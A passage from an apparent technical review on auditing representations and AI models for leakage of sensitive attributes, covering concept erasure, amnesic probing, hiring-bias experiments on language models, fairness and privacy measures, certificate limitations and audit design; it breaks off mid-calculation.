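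Askari and Golnari also applied LEACE to sex, race and age together. For each age group, they measured how much more often classifiers called ill patients healthy than in the largest age group. For patients under 40, this difference fell from 0.167 to 0.054 with BiomedCLIP and from 0.136 to 0.101 with RAD-DINO. But for patients of 80 and over, it went from −0.027 to +0.035 with BiomedCLIP, so erasure turned a small advantage into a small disadvantage. The difference between Black and White patients roughly halved with BiomedCLIP, from 0.095 to 0.044, but three training runs were too few to rule out chance.

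The results at new hospitals give the best reason to take encoding seriously even when a model looks fair today. Yang and colleagues tested their models on X-rays from other institutions. For effusion and age, models that were fairer at the original hospital were also fairer elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.98. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50. The correlation was negative for five of the 16 combinations of disease and attribute.

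They then compared ways of choosing a model using only data from the original hospital, across 42 combinations of new dataset, disease and attribute. On average, choosing the model whose features predicted the attribute least well gave smaller gaps at the new sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. A model may encode S without currently using it harmfully, then do worse when patients or equipment change.

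Changing the encoder may still be the wrong way to fix an existing gap. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) trained 117 chest X-ray classifiers on the frozen features of nine public encoders in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. Each classifier used one cutoff for all patients. Within each of the two hospitals that had recorded race, the researchers compared how well the classifiers ranked ill patients above healthy ones, and how often they raised false alarms, between racial groups.

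| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers with a significant race difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Classifiers with a significant race difference in false alarms | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding | 12 | 6 |

The pattern was the same for encoders that Lotfinia and colleagues trained on racially balanced data, and even for an untrained one. Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed findings, so the shared cutoff was stricter for some groups than for others. The tests could have missed moderate differences in AUROC, since a typical difference in MIMIC-CXR had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant. Still, the results are a reason to check the cutoff before retraining the encoder. Openly using race to set a separate cutoff for each group would reduce the difference in false alarms.

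### Removing the attribute to see whether decisions change

Amnesic probing is a general test of use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing a property from a model's representations and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. Applied to an audit, it has four steps:

1. Freeze both the encoder and the classifier g.
2. Train a linear auditor to predict S from Z, and delete the direction in Z that it relies on. Repeat until linear auditors fail.
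3. Run the same g on the edited representations.
4. Compare its decisions with the original ones.

If g ignores S, removing S should not change g's output. In experiments on the language model BERT, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well an auditor could predict a property and how much the model's task depended on it.

The test needs controls, since deleting any part of Z might damage g. One control is to delete the same number of random directions and check that this does less harm. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that random deletions had a larger effect than the original removal method in two of three cases. This did not happen with LEACE or with a simpler method that removes the difference between group means.

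In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) object that the direction the auditor relies on may contain information merely correlated with S. They prove that this can happen even when one part of Z separates the groups perfectly. Their auditor chooses the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups. If the task features also separate the groups among the people closest to the boundary, giving those features some weight widens the margin, so the auditor uses them.

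Deleting the auditor's direction can then make a fair classifier unfair. Suppose Z has a profession coordinate, equal to −1 or 1, and a gender coordinate, equal to −2 or 2. The classifier g uses only the sign of the first. In the auditor's training data the two are correlated, and it learns weights of 0.6 on profession and 0.8 on gender. It still predicts everyone's gender correctly. Deleting its direction changes two people with the same profession as follows:

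| | Before | After | Decision of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender coordinate 2 | (1, 2) | (−0.32, 0.24) | changes |
| Gender coordinate −2 | (1, −2) | (1.6, −1.2) | stays the same |

The classifier g did not use gender before the edit, but its decisions depend on gender afterward. An auditor running an amnesic test would wrongly conclude from the changed decisions that g had used gender before the edit. In experiments on text, Kumar and colleagues found that removing the attribute destroyed more task information the more strongly the attribute correlated with the task, until the classifier did no better than chance.

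This objection still applies with a more precise eraser. As the chest-tube study showed, LEACE also removes differences that come from the task label, so if Y and S are associated, it will change the scores of a linear classifier that uses only Y. A better test of whether a classifier uses S would remove S only among people with the same label, or change S in the original data and leave everything else unchanged.

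A test that shows no change can also be misleading. In Askari and Golnari's experiment, a neural auditor still predicted sex from RAD-DINO embeddings with an AUROC of 0.994 after LEACE, so a neural classifier could have kept using sex.

### Changing the name on a résumé

In hiring experiments, researchers can change S in the original data by putting a different name on the same résumé. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with 111 résumés of information-technology workers, asking language models whether to offer an interview. In simple tests with instructions not to discriminate, the models treated the names almost equally. When Karvonen and Marks added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black over White candidates and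 women over men, with differences of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates.

For four models with public weights, Karvonen and Marks also edited the internal representations. They computed the average difference between the representations of prompts about the two groups, scaled it, and took its direction u. They then replaced each representation's component along u with the midpoint b between the two groups:

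$$z' = z - (\langle z,u\rangle - b)\,u$$

Applying this edit for race and gender at every layer and text position reduced the differences to below 2.5 points in all cases, and usually to below 1. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

This is stronger evidence of use than a fall in accuracy, because the two versions of a résumé differ only in the name. In settings without bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points, which suggests that it didn't close the gap by damaging the model so badly that it rejected everyone. The directions came from separate synthetic prompts, and the edit also reduced the differences that appeared when anonymous résumés mentioned a historically Black or a mainly White college. Names and colleges can also signal other things, such as social class, so the edit may have removed more than race and gender.

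Finding an attribute doesn't show which group benefits from its use, because an auditor's accuracy could be the same whether the system favours one group, another, or neither. In newer experiments, the direction of the effect varied with the model and the attribute. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models on pairs of applications. Among OpenAI's models, one from 2023 favoured White candidates by 2.12 points, one from 2024 favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no clear difference. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that 29 models tended to favour women and Black candidates but penalize disabled ones.

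A model can also encode more than its behavior in one test shows. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reaches this conclusion from experiments that changed hiring decisions by altering internal representations, and the résumé tests that looked fair until someone added a company description are consistent with it. Telling a model to ignore an attribute is a weak safeguard. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of Japanese hiring, instructing five models to ignore gender did not reduce their preference for women, but deleting the candidate's name nearly eliminated it.

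### Which differences are unfair?

Even proof that g uses S does not settle the third claim, because people disagree about what fairness requires. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions in both groups, while equalized odds requires only equal error rates. Calibration requires a risk score to mean the same thing in both groups, so that among people who receive a score of 30%, 30% of each group have the condition.

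Suppose a disease affects 10% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. A test flags 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people in each group, so it satisfies equalized odds.

| Per 1,000 people | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Healthy and flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Share of the group that the test flags | 17% | 31% |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 47% | 77% |

The test violates demographic parity, with a gap of 0.14, and also leads to a calibration problem. If the groups are the same size and the system ignores S, its best estimate of a flagged person's risk is 67%, which is 20 points too high for group 0 and almost 11 points too low for group 1. A system that uses S can give each group the correct figure. But if doctors then treat everyone whose risk is above 50%, they will treat nobody in group 0, not even the 80 ill people whom the test caught. Their decisions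 no longer satisfy equalized odds, even though the scores are calibrated.

Yang and colleagues saw this conflict in their X-ray models. For the "no finding" label, models with smaller differences in error rates between age groups tended to have larger differences in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85. They also warn that enforcing equal error rates can make the model worse for everyone.

If fairness requires calibration within each group, a representation Z that reveals nothing about S is a concern, because it makes calibration impossible when base rates differ. Suppose the base rates are 10% in group 0 and 30% in group 1. A calibrated score must average 10% in group 0 and 30% in group 1. But if Z has the same distribution in both groups, any score computed from Z has the same average in both.

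The best argument for demographic parity is that the recorded Y may be wrong. Suppose 20% of each group is ill, but doctors have missed half of the cases in group 1. A classifier that reproduces the records perfectly will satisfy equalized odds and calibration when measured against those records, while missing half of the ill people in group 1. It will flag 10% of group 1 and 20% of the other group, a difference that a check for demographic parity would detect. Glocker and colleagues raise the same concern about systematic misdiagnosis, which resampling the test patients can't correct.

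When diagnostic labels are reliable, error rates and calibration are better standards than demographic parity, because groups of patients with different needs should not get care at equal rates. Demographic parity makes more sense where the labels record past discrimination, or where society has decided to distribute an opportunity equally. Hiring law and ethics often add a standard of equal treatment, under which changing only a person's race or gender should not change the decision.

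| Standard | What a successful auditor of Z supports | How to judge a deployed classifier g |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Some consumer could have a gap at least as large as the auditor's advantage | Compare the rates of positive decisions |
| Equalized odds | Nothing, unless the auditor succeeds among people with the same Y; then some consumer could have unequal error rates | Compare error rates, using reliable labels |
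| Calibration | No complaint; if base rates differ, calibration requires Z to contain information about S | Compare risk scores with outcomes in each group |
| Equal treatment | A consumer could treat people differently because of S | Change S, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decision changes |

Privacy differs from fairness because the auditor's prediction can itself be the harm. Banerjee and colleagues stressed that a model's ability to predict race was not the important issue, and they are right about the fairness of a diagnosis. But if an employer obtains an embedding and correctly infers that an applicant has a serious illness, the applicant has lost privacy even if the employer never acts on the inference.

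A positive audit therefore comes much closer to proving a privacy problem than to proving unfairness, provided that the recipient of Z should not learn S and could not have inferred it as accurately without Z. Using a classifier that ignores S does not solve the privacy problem, because anyone who has Z can still train an auditor to predict S.

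## What does a valid certificate leave unprotected?

Suppose a hospital has a certificate whose assumptions all hold, so the demographic parity gap of every downstream classifier is below the stated limit. That limit applies to an average over one population, for one attribute, and only when recipients have nothing but the representation Z. It also depends on the audit data being labeled honestly and on nobody changing the encoder afterwards.

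### Average and individual protection

An encoder could output S for 1% of people, chosen at random, and a blank for everyone else. The total variation distance between the groups would be 0.01, so a certificate of 0.01 would be correct. But if the hospital releases representations of 100,000 patients, the release reveals S with certainty for about 1,000 of them. A consumer could also turn down exactly the people whose Z puts them in group 1. That would openly discriminate against 1% of the group, yet the gap would still be only 0.01.

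Maximal leakage sounds like a remedy, but it isn't one. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define it as the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing Z can raise an attacker's chance of guessing any quantity that depends on the secret. When the secret is a binary S, their formula becomes

$$\log \sum_z \max(P_0(z), P_1(z)) = \log(1 + d_{TV})$$

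The sum is twice the optimal auditor's balanced accuracy, so for a binary attribute maximal leakage measures the same quantity as the certificate on a different scale. The 1% encoder has a maximal leakage of log 1.01. "Maximal" refers to what the attacker chooses to guess, but the measure still averages over outputs. Issa and colleagues explicitly assume a designer who tolerates an event that reveals the secret if its probability is very low.

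Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, object that this may not be good enough in settings such as healthcare. They compare two systems that each release one output about a secret with three equally likely values. An attacker guesses correctly two thirds of the time with either system, so their maximal leakage is the same. In one system, though, an output that occurs one time in six identifies the secret with certainty, while no output of the other ever makes an attacker more than two-thirds sure. Their alternative scores each output separately:

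$$\ell(z) = \log \max_s \frac{P(S=s \mid Z=z)}{P(S=s)}$$

If the groups are equal in size, the blank scores zero and an output that reveals S scores log 2, the highest possible value. A producer can limit the score of every output. Saeidian and colleagues also consider a weaker guarantee, which lets the score exceed the limit with a small probability, but they show that this guarantee can fail when a recipient processes the output further.

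Differential privacy is stricter still. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced it for databases in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. It limits the factor by which changing one person's record can change the probability of any output. They rejected total variation distance as an alternative, using an example much like the 1% encoder, in which someone publishes the record of one randomly chosen person out of n. Changing one record moves the distribution of outputs by a distance of only 1/n, yet every possible output reveals someone's record.

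The "local" version of differential privacy applies to an encoder that adds randomness to each person's data. For any two people's data x and x′, and any z, it requires

$$P(z \mid x) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P(z \mid x')$$

The 1% encoder fails for every ε, because the output "1" is impossible for someone in group 0. With ε = 0.1, a recipient who thought a person equally likely to be in either group could become at most 52.5% sure of the person's group, for every person and every output. This also means no classifier has a gap above 0.05. But the same limit applies to the task, so no pneumothorax detector trained on Z could have a balanced accuracy above 0.525.

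That is too much to give up for most releases, and a producer worried only about S can settle for a weaker guarantee. FARE already computes an upper limit on each group's share of every cell. In the three-cell example, the highest limit was 0.688, and all the limits hold simultaneously with 96% confidence. So nobody who knows only a person's cell should be more than 69% sure of that person's group. Publishing this number beside the certificate would require no extra computation, and it would immediately reveal the problem with the 1% encoder, because each of that encoder's revealing cells contains only one group.

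### Side information and repeated releases

Two releases can each have a valid certificate and still reveal S together. Let R be a fair coin toss, independent of everything about the person. The hospital releases Z₁ = R. Later it releases Z₂, the exclusive-or of R and S, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Z₁ is independent of S, and so is Z₂, because it is 1 for half of each group. The optimal auditor scores exactly 0.5 on each release, so certificates of zero would be correct for both. But anyone who has both bits can work out S, which is 1 exactly when they differ.

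*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that adding a feature to a representation can never reduce the largest possible gap in equalized odds, and that two features that each allow no gap can together allow a gap of 1. It notes that the result also holds for demographic parity.

A hospital that protects its embeddings with random noise could easily add the same noise to the new embeddings after upgrading its encoder. A recipient with both versions could then subtract one from the other, which cancels the noise and leaves the exact difference between the two encoders' outputs.

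Fresh noise prevents that, but small leaks still add up. Suppose each scan of a patient yields one bit that matches S 55% of the time, an advantage of 0.1. If the errors are independent, a recipient with 25 scans of the same patient can be right 69% of the time by majority vote, an advantage of 0.39. Recipients can often tell which records come from the same patient, as Bajar and colleagues found with brain scans.

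The releases may also come from different organisations. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, describe two hospitals in the same city that each publish an anonymised table of discharged patients. An employer knows Alice's age and postcode and knows that she visited both hospitals. Four records in one table could be hers, and six in the other. Only one diagnosis, AIDS, appears in both sets, so the employer learns why she went. Ganta and colleagues tried this attack on two census databases, and it worked against several popular methods of anonymisation, all of which publish exact sensitive values for small groups of people. Like those methods, a certificate for Z does not guarantee protection against a second release.

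The same problem arises with text and other data. *Metric-Normalized Posterior Leakage (mPL)* (2026) warns that an attacker can train one model on several correlated releases, such as views of the same image or recordings of the same speaker, and exceed the limit that holds for each release alone.

A producer who knows about the other release can audit the two together by treating the pair (Z₁, Z₂) as one representation. This requires labelled people who appear in both releases. It also loosens a certificate like FARE's, because two releases with 20 cells each can have up to 400 combinations. If the side information is the task label, the joint audit amounts to a test for conditional leakage.

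Nobody can list everything that recipients know, so protection against unknown side information has to come from the mechanism. Ganta and colleagues prove that the guarantees of differential privacy and two of its relaxations hold whatever else an attacker knows. The guarantee limits how much the release adds to the attacker's knowledge, but that knowledge may already be enough to guess S. The guarantees also combine predictably across releases, which Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, calls the most important property of differential privacy. In the simplest version, the ε values of the releases add up.

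The rule for adding ε values requires independent randomness in each release, and the coin example violates this requirement. Z₁ and Z₂ each satisfy local differential privacy with ε = 0, but the pair does not satisfy it for any ε. The total can also become large. Saeidian and colleagues cite a report that Apple used a small ε for each piece of data, but that the total could reach 16 per day. With ε = 16, a recipient's odds can change by a factor of almost nine million.

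### A different population

A certificate doesn't carry over to a hospital whose patients within each group differ from those in the audit. Lechner and colleagues prove that the gap there can be as large as 1 for an ordinary encoder.

Their argument applies to any classifier that doesn't give everybody the same decision. There must be a kind of person in one group whom it accepts and a kind of person in the other group whom it rejects. A population with only these two kinds of people has a gap of 1. In the three-cell example, the classifier that accepts only cell 3 had a gap of 0.2 at the first hospital. If another clinic sees only people from cell 1 in group 0 and only people from cell 3 in group 1, the gap there is 1, even though the first hospital had patients of both kinds. So no representation that lets a classifier treat people differently can guarantee demographic parity for every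 population.

A certificate can fail when the people within each group differ from those in the designer's data, though a change in group sizes alone does no harm. Such differences are likely, since different jobs, loans and clinics attract different people. Lechner and colleagues give the example of a bank where the designer's data have 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a local branch has 80 applicants from one and 37 from the other. The example is misleading because it shows only a change in group sizes.

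The theorem also assumes that the encoder is deterministic. With enough noise, the crude limit given earlier for noisy encoders holds for every population without any audit. For example, local differential privacy at ε = 0.1 keeps the gap below 0.05 wherever the hospital sends the encoder. But that encoder is nearly useless for every task, because keeping the gap small in every population means making any two people from different groups hard to tell apart. The gap in the worst population is as large as the distance between the outputs for the most distinguishable such pair.

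A certificate for equalized odds also depends on the task. Lechner and colleagues consider two tasks in the same population that are neither identical nor opposites, where at least one of the labels is more common in one group. They prove that no representation can allow perfect predictions for both tasks and also guarantee equalized odds for both. A consumer could use the classifier for one task to make decisions about the other.

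Real populations don't usually change as much as these proofs allow, but there is little evidence about how well certificates hold up. Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE on a one-year change in Californian census data, which is about as mild a shift as one could choose, and its results still got somewhat worse. In another test, they deleted up to 10% of the feature values in half of a national dataset and filled the gaps with typical values. Results got worse again, although they recomputed the certificate on the altered data. They leave both problems to later work.

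A producer can extend a certificate to the new hospital by assuming a limit on how much each group's distribution of Z changes. If each distribution is within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the audited one, the triangle inequality adds 0.05 for each of the two groups, so a certificate of 0.28 becomes 0.38.

Checking that assumption requires people labelled with S at the new hospital. Monitoring Z alone isn't enough. With equal groups, the three cells contain 40%, 30% and 30% of people overall. Suppose the groups' distributions change to these:

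| Cell | Group 0, audited | Group 1, audited | Group 0, new | Group 1, new | Everyone, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The overall distribution of Z is the same as before, so a monitor without labels would detect no change, even though the largest possible gap has risen from 0.2 to 0.8. If the new hospital can label a sample, it may as well repeat the certification instead of relying on the old result.

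### Combinations of attributes

A certificate for race gives no information about sex, since Z could be a copy of a person's sex and still be independent of race. Separate certificates for race and sex don't protect combinations of the two. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two races and two sexes, where the four combinations are equally common. A classifier accepts all Black men and White women and rejects all Black women and White men. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so the gaps in acceptance rate between races and between sexes are both zero.

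An encoder that outputs this decision as Z would get two correct certificates of zero, one for race and one for sex. This is the coin example with race and sex in place of R and S.

The remedy is simple for a few attributes. With two yes-or-no attributes, the producer treats the combination as one attribute with four values and certifies all six pairs of groups, as FARE's extension to several groups allows. But the number of groups grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups and 523,776 pairs. A sample of 50,000 people would contain about 49 from each group on average, and the producer would have to divide the error probability among more than half a million comparisons.

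Kearns and colleagues studied how hard it is to audit a single fixed classifier for many subgroups at once. This is easier than auditing a representation, which allows many classifiers. Their measure takes the difference between a subgroup's rate of positive decisions and the overall rate, then multiplies it by the subgroup's share of the population. With this weighting, the amount of data needed grows roughly with the number of attributes rather than the number of their combinations. But weighting by size brings back the problem with averages. If half of all people get a positive decision, a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population and never gets one scores only 0.005.

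The remaining problem is computational. A subgroup is defined by a rule about protected attributes, and if its acceptance rate is unusual, that rule helps predict the classifier's decisions. Finding the worst-treated subgroup is therefore a learning problem. Kearns and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts slightly better than a trivial guess whenever the class of rules contains one that does. This is hard in the worst case even for simple classes, such as subgroups defined by a list of conditions ("female, over 60 and disabled"), and no known fast algorithm is guaranteed to find the worst-treated subgroup.

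Ordinary learning methods may still do well on real data. Kearns and colleagues used fast regressions to search for subgroups defined by 18 protected attributes in a dataset about crime in American communities, and trained classifiers whose false-positive rates were approximately equal across the subgroups they could find. As with any auditor, the search may have missed a subgroup that was treated unfairly. The producer also has to specify in advance which kinds of subgroup count, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to at least one set of people, those it gets wrong.

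### Wrong labels, familiar test sets and later changes

A certificate assumes that the recorded values of S are correct. Suppose the records are wrong for 10% of people, at random, and the groups are equal in size. Each recorded group is then 90% one true group and 10% the other, so the distance between the recorded groups is only 80% of the true distance. A certificate of 0.28 from these records allows a true gap of up to 0.35. If the errors instead fall mostly in the cells that reveal S, the true gap could be as large as 0.48. A dishonest producer could shuffle the labels completely and get a certificate close to zero for an encoder that outputs S itself. An auditor could estimate the error rate by independently checking S for a random sample of the audited people, and then correct the limit.

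A producer who knows the test set in advance can cheat without changing the labels, with an encoder that outputs a blank for every person in the test set and S for everyone else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a subtler version for predictive models. A provider who knew the audit data could tamper with the training data so that a model was certified as over 99% accurate but was less than 30% accurate on fresh data from the same source. Reusing an audit set allows the same kind of cheating if producers learn its contents. The remedy is to finalize the encoder before drawing new people to test it on.

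Companies can also change a model after it passes. Recent research on this concerns audits of classifiers, not representations. It usually assumes that the company can change any of the model's answers except those for people the auditor checked, since the auditor could ask about them again. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proved that if the company's models are flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no way of choosing whom to check works better than random sampling.

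Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much room this leaves. If N is the number of people whose decisions the company could flip to widen the gap, B the number the auditor can check, and s_max the size of the larger group, the company can always increase the gap by at least

$$\frac{N-B}{s_{max}}$$

as long as N is larger than B. Suppose a company decides about 10,000 people, 5,000 in each group, and accepts half of each. To favour group 0, it could accept the 2,500 people it had rejected there and reject the 2,500 it had accepted in group 1, so N is 5,000. Even if the auditor spends 1,000 checks entirely on these people, the company can raise the gap from 0 to 0.8. Ruling out any increase would take 5,000 checks. In experiments with logistic regressions and neural networks, which can't flip answers quite so freely, the increases were smaller than this formula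 gives, but larger audits still did not eliminate them.

Companies also change their models for legitimate reasons, and a new audit for each change would be slow. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, propose that the company tell the auditor which models it might switch to. The auditor then estimates the current demographic parity gap and identifies the candidates that would preserve it. Ajarra and Basu prove that a limited sample is enough for this when the list of candidates is finite, but not for every infinite class of models.

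Unlike these audits, a certificate for Z covers every classifier, so a consumer can replace g as often as it likes, provided that g still uses only Z. But the producer could change the encoder so that it keeps the old outputs for the audited people and reveals S for everyone else. A cryptographic commitment, which Luck and colleagues recommend for certified models, would help here. The producer publishes a code that fixes the encoder without disclosing it, and later proves that each representation came from that encoder.

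If an update to the encoder only processes the old representation further, for example by merging two cells, the old certificate still holds. If the update splits a cell or uses anything else about the person, the producer needs a new certificate. If recipients have kept the old representations, the new certificate has to cover both versions together.

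## How should an audit be designed and reported?

Most producers will have no certificate for the representations they release. They can still run an audit in which the auditors have a fair chance of finding the sensitive attribute, and report how strong a signal the auditors could have missed.

Öztürk and colleagues' audit of TEMPER is a useful example because they also ran variations that show how an audit goes wrong. TEMPER is a linear map that compresses face embeddings of 512 numbers into shorter "templates". It is trained to hide either gender or ethnicity (one of four groups) while keeping the templates good for recognising people. The training data, VGGFace2, contain 3.1 million labelled photographs of 8,631 people.

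### The steps, and the error each one prevents

1. State what the recipient has: the exact numbers released, the labelled examples and any side information. Otherwise the auditor may be weaker than the recipient. The main TEMPER auditors learned from VGGFace2 and then faced people from other collections. Against one version of TEMPER, they predicted ethnicity with a balanced accuracy of 0.362 (chance is 0.25). Auditors that learned from fewer than 20,000 photographs, but from the same collection as the test people, reached 0.534. If the recipient is entitled to the task label, score the auditor among people with the same label.

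2. Split the data by person, not by record. Otherwise an auditor can recognise people and repeat their labels. One neural auditor was right about 88.7% of the photographs of people it had trained on, but its balanced accuracy on new people was 0.517. Keep the people used to fit an eraser out of the auditors' training data too, as He and colleagues did.

3. Freeze the encoder and train new auditors, because the encoder may have learned to defeat the old one. In a variant of TEMPER, the classifier from training never exceeded 0.518 for gender, while a new network scored at least 0.622 on the same models' templates.

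4. Vary the type and size of the auditors, and check that each one trains properly. Any single auditor may miss the pattern. On one set of templates, a neural network scored 0.500 and nearest neighbours 0.643. On another, a network without rescaled inputs or equal weights for the two groups called everybody male and scored 0.500. A network with both scored 0.704.

5. Choose among the auditors on validation people. Choosing by test score makes the winner look better than it is. The eraser shouldn't have seen the validation people either. When Öztürk and colleagues chose networks using people from TEMPER's own training data, the chosen networks scored only 0.484 to 0.530 for gender on those people, which gave little basis for a choice.

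6. Score the chosen auditor once, on test people. Every further attempt is another opportunity for a lucky result. The same applies to the eraser, since releasing whichever version has the lowest test score would understate its leakage. Fix the margin that will count as leakage before running this test.

### The highest of nine scores

Öztürk and colleagues fixed the settings of several auditors in advance instead of using the people in the validation set to choose one. They reported the highest balanced accuracy that any of these auditors reached on the people in the test set.

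| Auditor | Settings | Training photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 4 hidden layers of 1,024 units | all 3.1 million |
| Logistic regression | linear | all 3.1 million |
| Nearest neighbours | 1, 11 or 51 neighbours, with raw votes or votes adjusted for group size | 1 million |
| Support vector machine | Gaussian kernel | 86,000 |

Nearest neighbours supplies six scores and the other auditors one each. For gender, the test set had 33,584 photographs of 3,527 people.

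Even if the templates reveal nothing, each auditor's score varies around 0.5 by chance, so the highest of several scores tends to exceed 0.5. With 2,500 test people in each group, one auditor's score has a standard error of about 0.007. The highest of nine independent scores would average about 0.51, and there would be a 37% chance that at least one passed a 5% significance test. Real auditors make many of the same mistakes, so their highest score tends to exceed 0.5 by less, but no simple formula gives the amount.

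A permutation test measures it:

1. Keep every auditor's guesses for the test people.
2. Shuffle the gender labels between people, giving all photographs of a person the same label.
3. Recompute the nine scores and record the highest.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and take the value that 97.5% of the recorded scores do not exceed as the chance level.

The second step has to shuffle labels between people because photographs of the same person are not independent evidence. If an auditor gives the same answer for all of a person's photographs, 33,584 photographs provide only 3,527 independent results. Shuffling labels between individual photographs would then make the range of chance scores about three times too narrow.

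The chance level was between 0.500 and 0.514 for gender, depending on the templates, and between 0.254 and 0.257 for ethnicity. The table gives some of the gender results. Its last column is the share of same-person pairs that a face recognition system accepts when it wrongly accepts one in 1,000 pairs of different people.

| Templates | Highest auditor score | Same-person pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
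| Original embeddings | 0.960 | 97.6% |
| 22 dimensions, chosen without gender labels | 0.584 | 82.3% |
| TEMPER, 22 dimensions | 0.522 | 82.4% |
| TEMPER, 22 dimensions, more weight on hiding gender | 0.511 | 82.2% |
| DVPF, an older eraser, at its strongest setting | 0.505 | below 0.1% |

Of the two TEMPER scores, only 0.511 is indistinguishable from chance. The other, 0.522, is above the chance level for its templates, so it is evidence that they still reveal something about gender. Öztürk and colleagues call both scores "near chance", a label they apply to anything up to 0.525. An audit should also report how useful the templates are, because DVPF, in the last row, hid gender by making everybody's template nearly the same.

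The audit also needs to test what the recipient will get. A face recognition system often combines several photographs into one stored template. When Öztürk and colleagues tested combined templates with every auditor except the support vector machine, the score for the first TEMPER version rose from 0.520 to 0.529, above their threshold.

### Shuffling before training

The TEMPER test shuffles labels only after the auditors have made their predictions. Another version takes more computation but checks the whole procedure, because it also shuffles the training labels and trains new auditors each time. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of language-model-style networks, used ten such shuffles across three models. On a task where chance was 0.5, the auditors trained on shuffled labels averaged between 0.498 and 0.502, while those trained on the real labels scored at least 0.9997.

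An auditor can also use retraining to set the margin for a later test. He and colleagues' margin above chance was about 0.08 for the chest X-rays but only about 0.02 for the much larger set of celebrity photographs.

In research on language, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used a related control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so an auditor could predict the labels only by memorising words. An auditor's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether the auditor succeeded because of the property of interest.

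In an audit of people, the equivalent is one random label per person. Nobody can predict this label for people outside the training set, so a control score clearly above chance probably means some people are in both the training and test sets.

### An audit with five speakers

*What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (Chhaglani, 2026) tested whether embeddings from four encoders for detecting sounds such as alarms and coughs also reveal who is speaking. The data were 100 two-second clips of speech from three men and two women, and the auditor was a logistic regression with fixed settings.

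To test speaker identity, Chhaglani trained the auditor on one clip per speaker and tested it on five others, repeating this ten times. For gender, Chhaglani trained the auditor on 75% of the clips and tested it on the rest, using 20 random splits.

| Encoder | Speaker identity (chance 0.20) | Gender (chance 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| PANNs | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| AST | 0.51 | 0.88 |
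| YAMNet | 0.43 | 0.73 |

The identity test needs the same speakers in both sets, because the threat is that someone with one recording of a speaker could recognise them in another. The test shows that two seconds of labelled speech can be enough to identify a speaker, at least when there are only five candidates.

The gender test should have used different speakers for training and testing, but it used the same five for both. As Chhaglani states, the results therefore apply only to these speakers. An auditor that recognised the five voices and matched each one to the speaker's gender would score just as well. To check for this, one could train the auditor to distinguish each possible pair of speakers from the other three. Only one of the ten pairs is the two women. If the auditor does about as well on the other nine, it has probably learned to recognise the voices rather than gender.

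More clips from the same five speakers can't fix this, because there are only ten ways to choose two of the five. Even if the two women gave the highest score of all ten pairs, that would happen by chance one time in ten, so the result can't be significant at the 5% level. With ten men and ten women, there are 184,756 possible groupings, so a significant result is possible.

Chhaglani also tried a measure that needs neither labels nor an auditor. It estimates how strongly each embedding depends on the output of a network built to recognise speakers. The estimate was highest for CLAP (0.448) and lowest for YAMNet (0.264), the same two extremes as in the identity test. This could be an easy way to screen encoders, although it doesn't directly measure how well anyone could identify a speaker.

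### How many test people are enough?

Suppose a producer wants to detect a balanced accuracy of 0.51 with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true score is 0.51. With n test people in each group and an auditor that is right about half the time in both, the standard error is

$$SE = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n} + \frac{0.25}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{8n}}$$

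The result is significant if the measured score is at least 1.645 standard errors above 0.50. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true score must be another 0.842 standard errors higher. So 0.01 must equal 2.487 standard errors, which gives

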